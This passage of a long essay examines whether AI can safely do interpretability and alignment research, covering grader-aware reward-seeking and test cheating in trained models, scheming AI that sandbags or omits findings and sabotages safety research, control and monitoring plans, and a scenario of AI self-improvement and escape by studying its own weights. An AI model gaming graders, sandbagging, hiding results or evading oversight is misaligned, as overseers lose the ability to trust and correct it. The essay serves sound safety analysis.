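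These versions had no safety training, and o3 is an old model. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. But Højmark and colleagues cite related findings by Anthropic on newer models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

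Badly designed training tasks seem to make the problem worse. In versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points on one coding style, compared with 33 in the original model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the normal model on other alignment tests unless it took them to be graded too. A developer who knew such a model only from conversation could easily misjudge how it would behave as a researcher, because research tasks tend to look like graded ones.

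*Physics of RL* gives theoretical reasons to expect more of this. It uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. As the variety grows, a trick that works on only one kind of task gets less reinforcement, whereas working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. In the model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

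A trait can also spread when nobody rewards it. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, $w$ is how much training favours that output, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany success, even if it contributes nothing to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that went along with quality spread, and one that went along with poor quality declined. If reviewers reward confident, finished reports, and those reports also tend to be reassuring, an AI researcher could become more reassuring without anyone having wanted it to.

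A developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' design to test for this. Two copies of the AI researcher would examine the same target model. One would learn that the grader rewards finding problems and the developers want clean results, and the other would learn the reverse. If they reached very different conclusions, neither report would deserve much trust. Similar conclusions would be encouraging, but both copies could still be wrong in the same way.

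### Errors shared with the target model

Copies of a model tend to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that training models against the same grader makes this worse, because they all learn the grader's biases.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this matters. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the faults in a model. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the faults. If they always miss the same faults, they jointly miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. The general formula is

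$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each check and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for fully correlated ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, the two checks jointly miss 2.8% of the faults, nearly three times as many as a team that assumed independence would expect. A team can estimate $\rho$ by planting known faults in test models and counting how many both checks miss, though the estimate may not hold for faults unlike the planted ones.

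The danger is greatest when the AI researcher is closely related to the target. If training has led both to treat agreeing with the user as a form of honesty, the AI researcher might find the feature that makes the target flatter people and label it "honesty" in good faith. A causal test would not expose the mistake if the same AI judged the results, because turning the feature up would produce answers it considers honest.

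One reply to the circularity objection is to compare explanations from unrelated models, since an explainer from another developer is less likely to share the mistake. But it may also be less accurate, since copies explained their targets' features well. A sensible compromise is to have a copy propose explanations and an unrelated model check them.

This assumes that the two models make different errors, but their errors may be similar because developers train on similar text and use human approval in similar ways. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that correlations can change suddenly. If a new model acquires an ability that many earlier studies assumed it lacked, all of those studies can fail together.

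### Deliberate deception

Scheming is worse than ordinary error because a scheming AI could put its mistakes where they do the most damage. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults together miss at most 10% on average, but that doesn't protect overseers if the AI chooses which faults to miss. It could earn an excellent record by reporting nearly everything accurately, and still leave out the one finding that concerned its own aims. According to Transformer, experimenters have already caught some models omitting key information or trying to sabotage safety research.

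Carlsmith compares overseeing an AI researcher to reviewing an employee's work. An employer who worries about mistakes, or about staff angling for good performance reviews, needs some checks. Those checks must be much stricter if the employer suspects that someone is trying to make the company fail, because a saboteur will try to avoid detection long after the review is over.

A scheming AI could also deliberately do worse work than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. In interpretability, this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary failure, since honest agents also give up early and report that there was nothing to find. Success in other sciences would also be less reassuring, because an AI could do excellent work in biology and still sandbag on alignment.

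In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sets out two ways to proceed: prevent scheming, or obtain sound work despite it.

Preventing scheming may turn out to be easy. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and suggested that the first AI systems able to do alignment research at the level of top humans might be fairly similar to those models. Scheming requires an AI that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals, and a useful research assistant may not need all of these. Some people argue that any AI capable of serious science at that level would scheme by default. Carlsmith leaves the question open, but notes that this view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming AI could do.

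The hopeful view assumes that what is true of current models will remain true of more capable ones. The o3 results are a reason for caution, since the model's dispositions changed within a single training run. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, and the second kind would be much more dangerous.

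If scheming does arise by default, developers will have to detect and remove it, which requires evidence that is robust to manipulation. Carlsmith acknowledges that a scheming AI could distort the results of behavioural tests, and perhaps of interpretability tools if it can control its internal states. The problem becomes fully circular if a possibly scheming AI also builds the tools for detecting scheming.

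A developer would need even more to get sound work from a scheming AI: checks strong enough to catch sabotage, a way to get the AI's full effort, and control over anything else dangerous it might do. Carlsmith considers this very dangerous and thinks developers should look for another plan first. If they do it at all, he thinks they should do it only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more optimistic about using such an AI for experiments and formal proofs than for conceptual work. In interpretability, a causal test from an untrusted AI might therefore be worth having, but accepting a new definition of "goal" from it would be much riskier.

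Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough, and that handing over virtually all safety work would then require AI systems that are not scheming. It recommends handing over the work to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

### Relying less on trust

A more modest version of the same precaution is to use a weaker or narrower model as the explainer. A small network that can only label features probably can't plan to deceive anyone. This approach works only if such a limited model can still explain the target well enough, which becomes less likely as targets grow more capable.

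Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan to keep this gap small by having each generation of agents help assess a slightly more capable successor. The plan requires that the first generation is not scheming and that every later assessment is right, because a single mistake could put a scheming agent in charge of assessing the next generation. Carlsmith likewise accepts that if people needed a lot of AI help to build a trustworthy AI researcher, the help would have to come from something other than that researcher, "on pain of circularity". He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one mainly by doing more of the experimental work they already know how to evaluate.

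It is safer still to require evidence that people or a proof checker can verify without trusting the AI. This assumes that the important claims can be checked this way and that the checking tools are sound. Even then, the AI can mislead people with a report that contains only true results by leaving out important ones. People should therefore choose some of the tests themselves, including tests that the AI did not know about when it wrote its report.

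### How much interpretability can detect

Interpretability might not be able to rule out deception even if every researcher were honest. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) rejects his earlier view that looking inside an AI was the way to get highly reliable safeguards. His reasoning had been that a deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

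Nanda now thinks this applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Current interpretability tools miss features and make errors, and researchers have no known right answers to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside their clearer structure. Proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough or whether it would take 99.99%. For systems much smarter than people, Nanda doubts that any current approach will lead to high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

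His pessimism applies mainly to research led by humans, because he doesn't feel able to predict what a huge number of highly capable AI systems working on interpretability could achieve. His argument is therefore not a forecast that delegating the research to AI will fail.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence, because it can provide a signal partly independent of behavioural tests. In the formula for two checks, a mediocre second check can be valuable if $\rho$ is low. For example, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, might pick up something suspicious even when the model behaves perfectly in a test. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how his team gave up on fully understanding models and turned to work that it could validate on current ones.

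Simple tools such as probes also suit delegation, since people can inspect a probe's training examples and measure its error rate on cases they already understand. But if the same AI researcher designs both the behavioural tests and the probe, the two are much less independent. People should therefore build at least one themselves or get it from an unrelated source.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a more ambitious way out of this circularity. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, without whatever might be hidden in the rest, and use it as a trusted overseer while they worked on the remainder. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. A further problem with current tools came up in the same discussion. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction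 of a model's activity can carry information that nobody has noticed, so running the reconstruction would not guarantee that people were running only what they understood.

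## Whether self-understanding would speed up self-improvement

An AI doing interpretability research can be honest and correct and still do harm if someone uses its findings to build a more capable system before anyone can control that system. Better checking doesn't prevent this, because reliable findings are also more useful to anyone trying to improve the model. This risk is the main worry in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*.

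### The argument and its premises

People who doubt that AI could improve itself very suddenly often argue that a better model needs another training run, which takes a lot of time and many chips. The post's author thinks an AI that understood itself could skip the training run. It would translate the algorithms its network had learned into ordinary code, then improve the code by reasoning about it, with only its weights and "pen and paper". It wouldn't have to understand the whole network, because it could convert some parts and leave the others alone.

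The author accepts that even a capable AI might need a couple of years to work out its own internals. But this route might suit an AI that was wary of training a successor, which might not share its aims. Editing its own code would give it more control over the result.

For the process to run away, each improvement must lead to a larger one. The author writes this condition as $k > 1$. On the usual reading, $k$ is the size of each gain relative to the one before, so that the total gain is

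$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

If $k$ is 0.8, the total gain never exceeds five times the first gain. If $k$ is 1.2, it reaches about 26 times the first gain after ten rounds and keeps growing. Nobody has measured $k$ for an AI that rewrites itself.

Nearly all the premises are empirical:

| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can work out the algorithms its own network uses | Empirical | Agents explain small networks fairly well and large ones only in pieces |
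| Those algorithms fit into short, readable code | Empirical | True of at least one small network, unknown for a whole language model |
| Improving that code costs much less than retraining | Empirical | No direct test |
| The improvements compound ($k > 1$) | Empirical | No direct test |
| New abilities get round the training that kept the system in line | Empirical, but hard to test in advance | Alignment training sometimes fails in unfamiliar situations |
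| Every neural network is equivalent to an explicit formula | Mathematical | True |

When critics asked whether networks can become algorithms, the author answered partly with the mathematical claim. That claim is true, but the formula for a language model would be as opaque as its weights. The argument requires code short enough to reason about, and mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that such code exists.

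The premise about alignment has some support from inside the industry. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He expects more capable models to meet situations increasingly unlike their training, where the values they learned may not carry over. But he is describing models that improve through ordinary training, and a system that rewrote itself might be better or worse at preserving its aims.

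### A network that learned to add

The author's best example of turning a network into an algorithm comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), whose *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* took apart a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. This kind of addition works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 gives 37 (150 minus 113).

The network was a one-layer transformer, the same general design as a language model, with a little over 200,000 weights, going by its published dimensions. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy "grokking".

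Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It used five frequencies,

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

and for each frequency $w$ it did the following:

1. It turned each number into a position on a circle, so that $a$ became $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ became $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.

2. It combined the two positions into the position of the sum:

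$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It compared this position with every possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. It added up the results for the five frequencies, giving each some weight, and chose the $c$ with the highest total.

Moving 113 steps turns the position through $113w = 2\pi k$, a whole number of full circles, so 150 and 37 land on the same point without a separate step for the wrap-around at 113.

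With $a = 100$ and $b = 50$, the right answer is $c = 37$. The difference $a+b-c$ is then 113, and the cosine is exactly 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would not clearly separate 37 from the other answers. At $k = 14$, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency make almost one full turn. Two of the other frequencies also give 45 a high score, but the remaining two give it a negative score. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

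The evidence for this account is unusually complete. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the error measure on unseen pairs from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. In this one case, an explicit formula did slightly better than the network it described, without retraining, although the network already got nearly every answer right.

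A programmer would write the same sum as `(a + b) % 113`, which takes a computer only an addition and, if the total is 113 or more, a subtraction. The author expects anyone who understood the network's roundabout method to replace it with a few lines of machine code. The code would be faster, exact and easy to change. A programmer who wanted to add modulo 127 would edit one number, whereas the network would need retraining.

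This is a fair picture of what the author fears, but it leaves out how people got the better program. Nanda and colleagues knew what task the network was doing before they examined it, and the short program was not in the weights. The task is also exactly defined, so anyone can prove that the code is right. An AI that wanted to rewrite its own judgement about which scientific idea to pursue would have neither advantage.

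### How much of cognition is like arithmetic

Seth Herd, the critic who thought people could understand a network well enough to build an aligned AGI, agreed that brains do arithmetic very inefficiently but thought arithmetic was exceptional. In his view, most thinking depends on learned associations that don't compress into short code, and neural networks already store and use them quite efficiently.

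Planning is his main example. He believes that people plan with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences of steps and concentrates on the promising ones. The procedure fits into a short program, but it works well only with good guesses about which possibilities are relevant and how each will turn out, and those guesses come from large networks with a lot of experience. Herd also pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are easy to program while seeing and walking, which people find easy, are very hard. Networks can also keep learning from new data, which fixed code can't do unless someone finds an efficient way for it to learn.

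The author replied that Herd was mixing up the learned algorithm with the process that learns it. Networks may be the best way to find algorithms without being the best way to run them. The author compared training to evolution, which never produced steel bones because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Training also moves by small improvements, so a designer might reach algorithms that training can't. The author asked Herd to name any non-trivial algorithm that works better inside a network than as code, and suggested that people have barely explored writing such algorithms as code.

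The comparison with bones gives a good reason to think that better algorithms exist than the ones training finds, but it also weakens the case that interpretability would reveal them. If training can't reach an algorithm, the algorithm isn't in the network, so studying the network won't uncover it, just as studying a skeleton won't teach anyone to make steel. Self-understanding might still help by showing which parts of the system were badly made. The author also concedes that no hand-written program comes close even to GPT-2. People wrote AI programs by hand for decades before neural networks overtook them, so this area has been explored more than the author suggests.

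Herd granted that the argument needs only some functions to convert. How much this would achieve depends on their share of the total. If code runs a fraction $f$ of a system's work $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole system speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If only 10% of the work converts, the system gets at most 11% faster, even if the converted part takes no time. A tenfold speedup requires at least 90% of the work to convert. The formula covers only speed, and removing a few errors early in a chain of reasoning could also improve the quality of everything that follows. But a language model can already use a calculator or write and run a program, so it can get much of that benefit without knowing anything about its own weights. Herd himself thinks that adding ordinary algorithms to language models is a clear path to AGI.

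Later work has not extended the example very far. Khan and colleagues' agents recovered the roles of components in 84 small networks, but people had trained those networks to follow known programs. In a language model with ordinary training, the circuit those agents explained best also did arithmetic. More than three years after the post, Pachocki writes that researchers can identify small mechanisms in these systems but still have no description of their overall behaviour that people can fully understand. The author's crucial premise therefore still depends mostly on toy networks, though this doesn't prove Herd right about the limits of compression. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also notes that different toy networks may learn different methods for the same sum.

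Later in the exchange, the author described the post more modestly, as a reply to people who call runaway self-improvement impossible because training is expensive. The post succeeds as that reply, since it only has to show that the route it describes is possible, not that it is the most likely one.

### Findings that help people build better models

Interpretability could also speed up AI development less dramatically, by giving human engineers ideas. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) mentions two papers on improving models whose authors reportedly confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Induction heads are attention heads that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before.

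Mckernon and Shovelain's other example is DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found a better way to divide a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of training. DeepMind then trained a model that beat its competitors. But the finding came from comparing many training runs, not from looking inside a network, so it doesn't show that interpretability improves models. The induction-head case is some evidence that it does, although a motivation is much weaker evidence than a measured gain. The agents in Chen and colleagues' August 2026 experiment used internal directions to produce better training data, but the aim was to make models safer, and the models became worse at following instructions.

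Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he wrote that the field was not close to findings that would greatly improve models, but that he expected this to change. He thinks that if researchers ever understand AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will first come across serious ways to make it more capable. He therefore wants them to keep such findings private, and suggests a network across organisations whose members share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

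His proposal is narrower than a call for secrecy. He considers it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research, and he accepts that closing interpretability research now would slow a field that needs to grow. He says he has no good solution to this conflict.

The drawbacks of secrecy are easy to underestimate. One reader of Soares's post compared interpretability tools to open-source software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. The reader would accept AI abilities arriving six months earlier if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. Another reader worried that if only cautious researchers held back, careless ones would build the fastest-moving systems.

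It may also be impossible to sort findings into safe and dangerous ones. Another reader argued that any method of reliably steering a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability. Pachocki gives some support for this from OpenAI's history, where training models on human feedback was an advance in alignment and also key to making the early AI assistants work.

Mckernon and Shovelain think the choice of topic and audience can still reduce the risk. They consider explanations meant for people much safer than explanations meant for an AI. They also consider research into a model's values safer than research into how it plans, which someone could use to make it plan better. They name the modular addition work as an example of research too specialised to have much direct use for capabilities. That is a little awkward for the argument about self-rewriting, which uses the same work to illustrate the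 danger.

The case for human-directed interpretability is that it gives developers a chance to find a problem and stop. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah, one of the field's founders, hopes this would work. Developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found a dangerous substitute for the intended aim, they could discard the model and train another. The method works only while the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. A reader of the 2023 post similarly thought that OpenAI's neuron explanations slightly reduced the risk of catastrophe because they helped people check a system, and that the danger would come from leaving people out. The post's author agreed that people should be involved but doubted that they could keep up if self-improvement were very fast.

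### AI-led research in 2026

In 2023, people could only speculate about how fast AI could improve itself. Several companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to building AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

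The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, does not measure how much it speeds up research. If that work had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the speed-up would be only 1.35 times by the formula above. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people spend time supervising it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was moving twice as fast.

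Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share that agents handled entirely had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

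Statements by Google's leaders have been bolder. In the same week that the Argon model became public, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI helping to develop its successors was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities. He may have been describing a change since the October report, because Google had released more models by the time he spoke, or he may have meant something looser than a measurable acceleration. The published accounts of the interview give no measurements that would settle this, so his statement is better evidence of what DeepMind's leadership believes than of how fast its research is moving.

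People also remain involved, according to OpenAI's figures. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the work researchers handed over.

None of these measurements isolates interpretability's contribution. Anthropic estimates who led the work, Google tracks how good its models become, and OpenAI counts how often people have to step in. AI could greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments without understanding how models think. Pachocki expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, but he attributes it mainly to computing power and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If he is right, an AI confined to pen and paper would lack the main driver of progress.

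Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of AI agents the same budget to improve a small model, with interpretability tools for only one group. If that group found better changes, and the changes still helped in larger models, the difference between the groups would measure how much self-understanding adds. The tools should let agents change the model's internals as well as read them, since agents that can only observe activity tend to miss causes. Repeating the test with the improved models as the agents would give a rough first idea of whether the gains shrink or grow with each round.

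### The proposed ban

Under the post's proposal, no laboratory would let an AGI look at its own weights or those of any copy. Developers would also train the system not to expand its own cognitive abilities, because a well-meaning AI might otherwise study itself without realising the danger.

This would prevent the most direct version of the scenario, in which an AI opens its own network, finds an inefficient part and rewrites it. It would be fairly simple to enforce inside a company that controls the weights and supervises its agents. Mint reports that Anthropic already uses an automatic monitor to check every action by agents on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. Such a monitor could block requests to open particular files.

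But it is hard to say what counts as a copy. A small amount of further training changes the weights without changing much of what the model has learned, so a rule that covered only identical files would be useless. A rule that also covered all descendants of the same original model would still miss close relatives. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B was as good at describing features of the newer Llama-3.1-8B as a copy of that model was. An AI could learn a good deal about itself by studying a relative, and nobody has a principled way to decide how distant a relative must be to fall outside the rule.

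One reader asked whether an AI with access to other computers could also train a twin, a new model trained on similar data until its abilities matched the AI's own, and study that instead. Another replied that the twin would probably end up with different aims, so its weights would be a less useful guide. That matters for an AI trying to understand its own aims, but less for one looking only for better ways to store facts or search for plans, provided that networks trained in similar ways work alike. The author hoped that developers could prevent twins too, but this requires controlling the AI's computing resources as well as its access to files.

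Human researchers could unintentionally give the AI the same knowledge by publishing explanations of the model that the AI can read. The ban would therefore need something like Soares's restrictions on publication to be effective against an AI that was good at using what it read. The ban also wouldn't block the other routes to self-improvement that the author mentions, better chips and better network designs, which AI systems can work on without examining themselves.

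A rule for laboratories also wouldn't reach everyone. Li and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download, so a person at home could ask such a model to examine its own files. The proposed ban assumes the AI is still under some control, but an escaped AI could examine itself despite the ban.

Forbidding an AI to examine itself would harm safety considerably, because a copy of a model is often the best available system for explaining it. Developers would lose less by allowing self-examination and controlling any changes that follow. An AI could label features and run causal tests on a sealed copy of itself, but it would not be allowed to change any model that people use, or any model that trains a successor, until people had approved the change and tested the result. At Google DeepMind, people already check all code changes before release.

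That rule covers the rewriting, which is the step that makes the author's scenario dangerous. But if the AI later escaped its developers' control, it would keep what it had learned, and it would have learned less if it had been banned from looking at the weights. How much less depends on whether the weights contain anything that would help an AI redesign itself. In the modular addition network, the better program came from outside the network, which is only weak evidence that they don't.

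## Whether explaining one model explains others

The author of *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* expects that fully interpreting one mind would give little insight into minds in general. Whether that is right depends on how far a finding has to carry. Take the circuit that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". It might also turn up in:

1. the same model on new inputs, such as questions about other cities
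2. a retrained version, with the same design and data but different random starting weights
3. models of other designs, including ones trained on pictures instead of text
4. minds of any kind, including human brains and AI systems that nobody has built yet

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### New inputs to the same model

Even within one model, explanations often cover less than their labels suggest, as with the "previous-token head" that Haklay and colleagues re-examined. Barez and colleagues describe a similar gap in a feature for words starting with S, which doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its role. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss such cases.

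The stand-in models that researchers use to trace circuits have this problem on a larger scale. When researchers add corrections for one prompt, a stand-in can match the original model exactly on that prompt. Barez and colleagues report that without the corrections, the top prediction of a stand-in for an 18-layer model matched the original's on only about half of a set of ordinary prompts.

Another objection is that even a complete and correct account of a model's internals might not predict its behavior, because what an agent does also depends on its surroundings, which its actions change. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often can't do this for an ecosystem, because there may be no way to calculate the outcome faster than the ecosystem reaches it. This property is called computational irreducibility.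 If a capable AI and its environment form such a system, the most efficient way to learn what the AI will do in that environment is to run it there. Knowing its internals might then help people explain an accident afterwards but not foresee it.

This argument relies on an analogy with biology, and nobody has shown that AI agents are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, irreducibility rules out only detailed predictions. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and an ecologist who can't tell which tree will fill a gap in the canopy may still predict the rough mix of species in the forest. People who make the argument accept this but expect coarse predictions to be narrow in scope.

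Coarse predictions may be enough for many safety decisions. A company that wants a model to handle its payments needs to know whether the model would hide a mistake, but not what words it would use. But the model could hide a mistake in a huge range of situations, so people would still have to test the prediction in many environments.

### Parts that recur across models

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features and circuits. Much of its early support came from image models. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) recount that in 2020 Olah and colleagues found two kinds of detector in the early layers of many image models. One responds to curves, and the other to boundaries between finely textured and smooth areas. The circuits behind these detectors were also analogous across models.

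*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) collects further examples. Some come from model stitching, in which researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network works well, the two networks represent information in compatible ways where they are joined. In a 2015 stitching study of image models, early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. The parts that recur most reliably across models may therefore be those closest to the raw input, whereas a safety auditor usually cares more about later layers.

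In language models, the standard example is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Orla Fenwick" and later mentions "Orla" again. To predict "Fenwick", the circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "Fenwick", a previous-token head records that the word before was "Orla".
2. At the second "Orla", the induction head looks for a position with that record. It finds "Fenwick" and makes "Fenwick" more likely as the next word.

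The circuit works for names the model has never seen, because it copies from the text and needs no stored facts. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, so the finding applies to a very wide class of models. But a one-layer transformer can't implement this circuit, since the induction head needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Someone who had studied only one-layer models would therefore never have found it.

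### One task and several algorithms

Models might use different algorithms even when some of the parts are the same. Small networks are good for testing this, because researchers can train many of them and analyze each one in detail.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One of these groups consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and has to give the single rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as both together. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement a matrix $\rho$, a grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks exploit this:

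1. They look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. They multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, they compute $\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, which is highest when $c = ab$.

Here $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The circle method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

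Each group has several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any selection of them. The main network in the study relied on two, called "sign" and "standard". Other networks learned different sets, in different numbers and in a different order, even when they differed only in their random starting point. Someone who had studied only the main network might have predicted that removing the "standard" matrices would severely impair another network, even though that network might never have learned them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, so interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand the others.

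Researchers dispute even the general principle. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as earlier work and found a different algorithm. It sorts elements into cosets, sets whose members count as equivalent, much as 1 and 4 do when only the remainder after dividing by 3 matters. Since the training conditions were the same, the disagreement may well lie in the explanations rather than the networks.

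The best-known challenge to universality is *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds the angles of two positions on a circle. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally used a different method, called the Pizza.

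A Pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the "slice" that contains the point. For a circle with frequency $w$, the two methods give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$
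$$\text{Pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The Clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, and the Pizza method does the same for 4 + 4. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the Pizza method gives every answer a score of 0, which leaves no way to pick out the right one. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and the network uses several circles, so a pair that scores low on one circle can score higher on another.

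Someone who knew only the Clock would have predicted that the distance between the numbers doesn't affect accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and a Clock network reached 100%.

The Clock formula was the wrong explanation of the reduced Pizza network, but it still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula. In a large model, where nobody has the right formula to compare with, researchers could easily mistake a 75% fit for a correct explanation.

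Many of the networks did not clearly fit either explanation. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers.

### What a wider comparison changed

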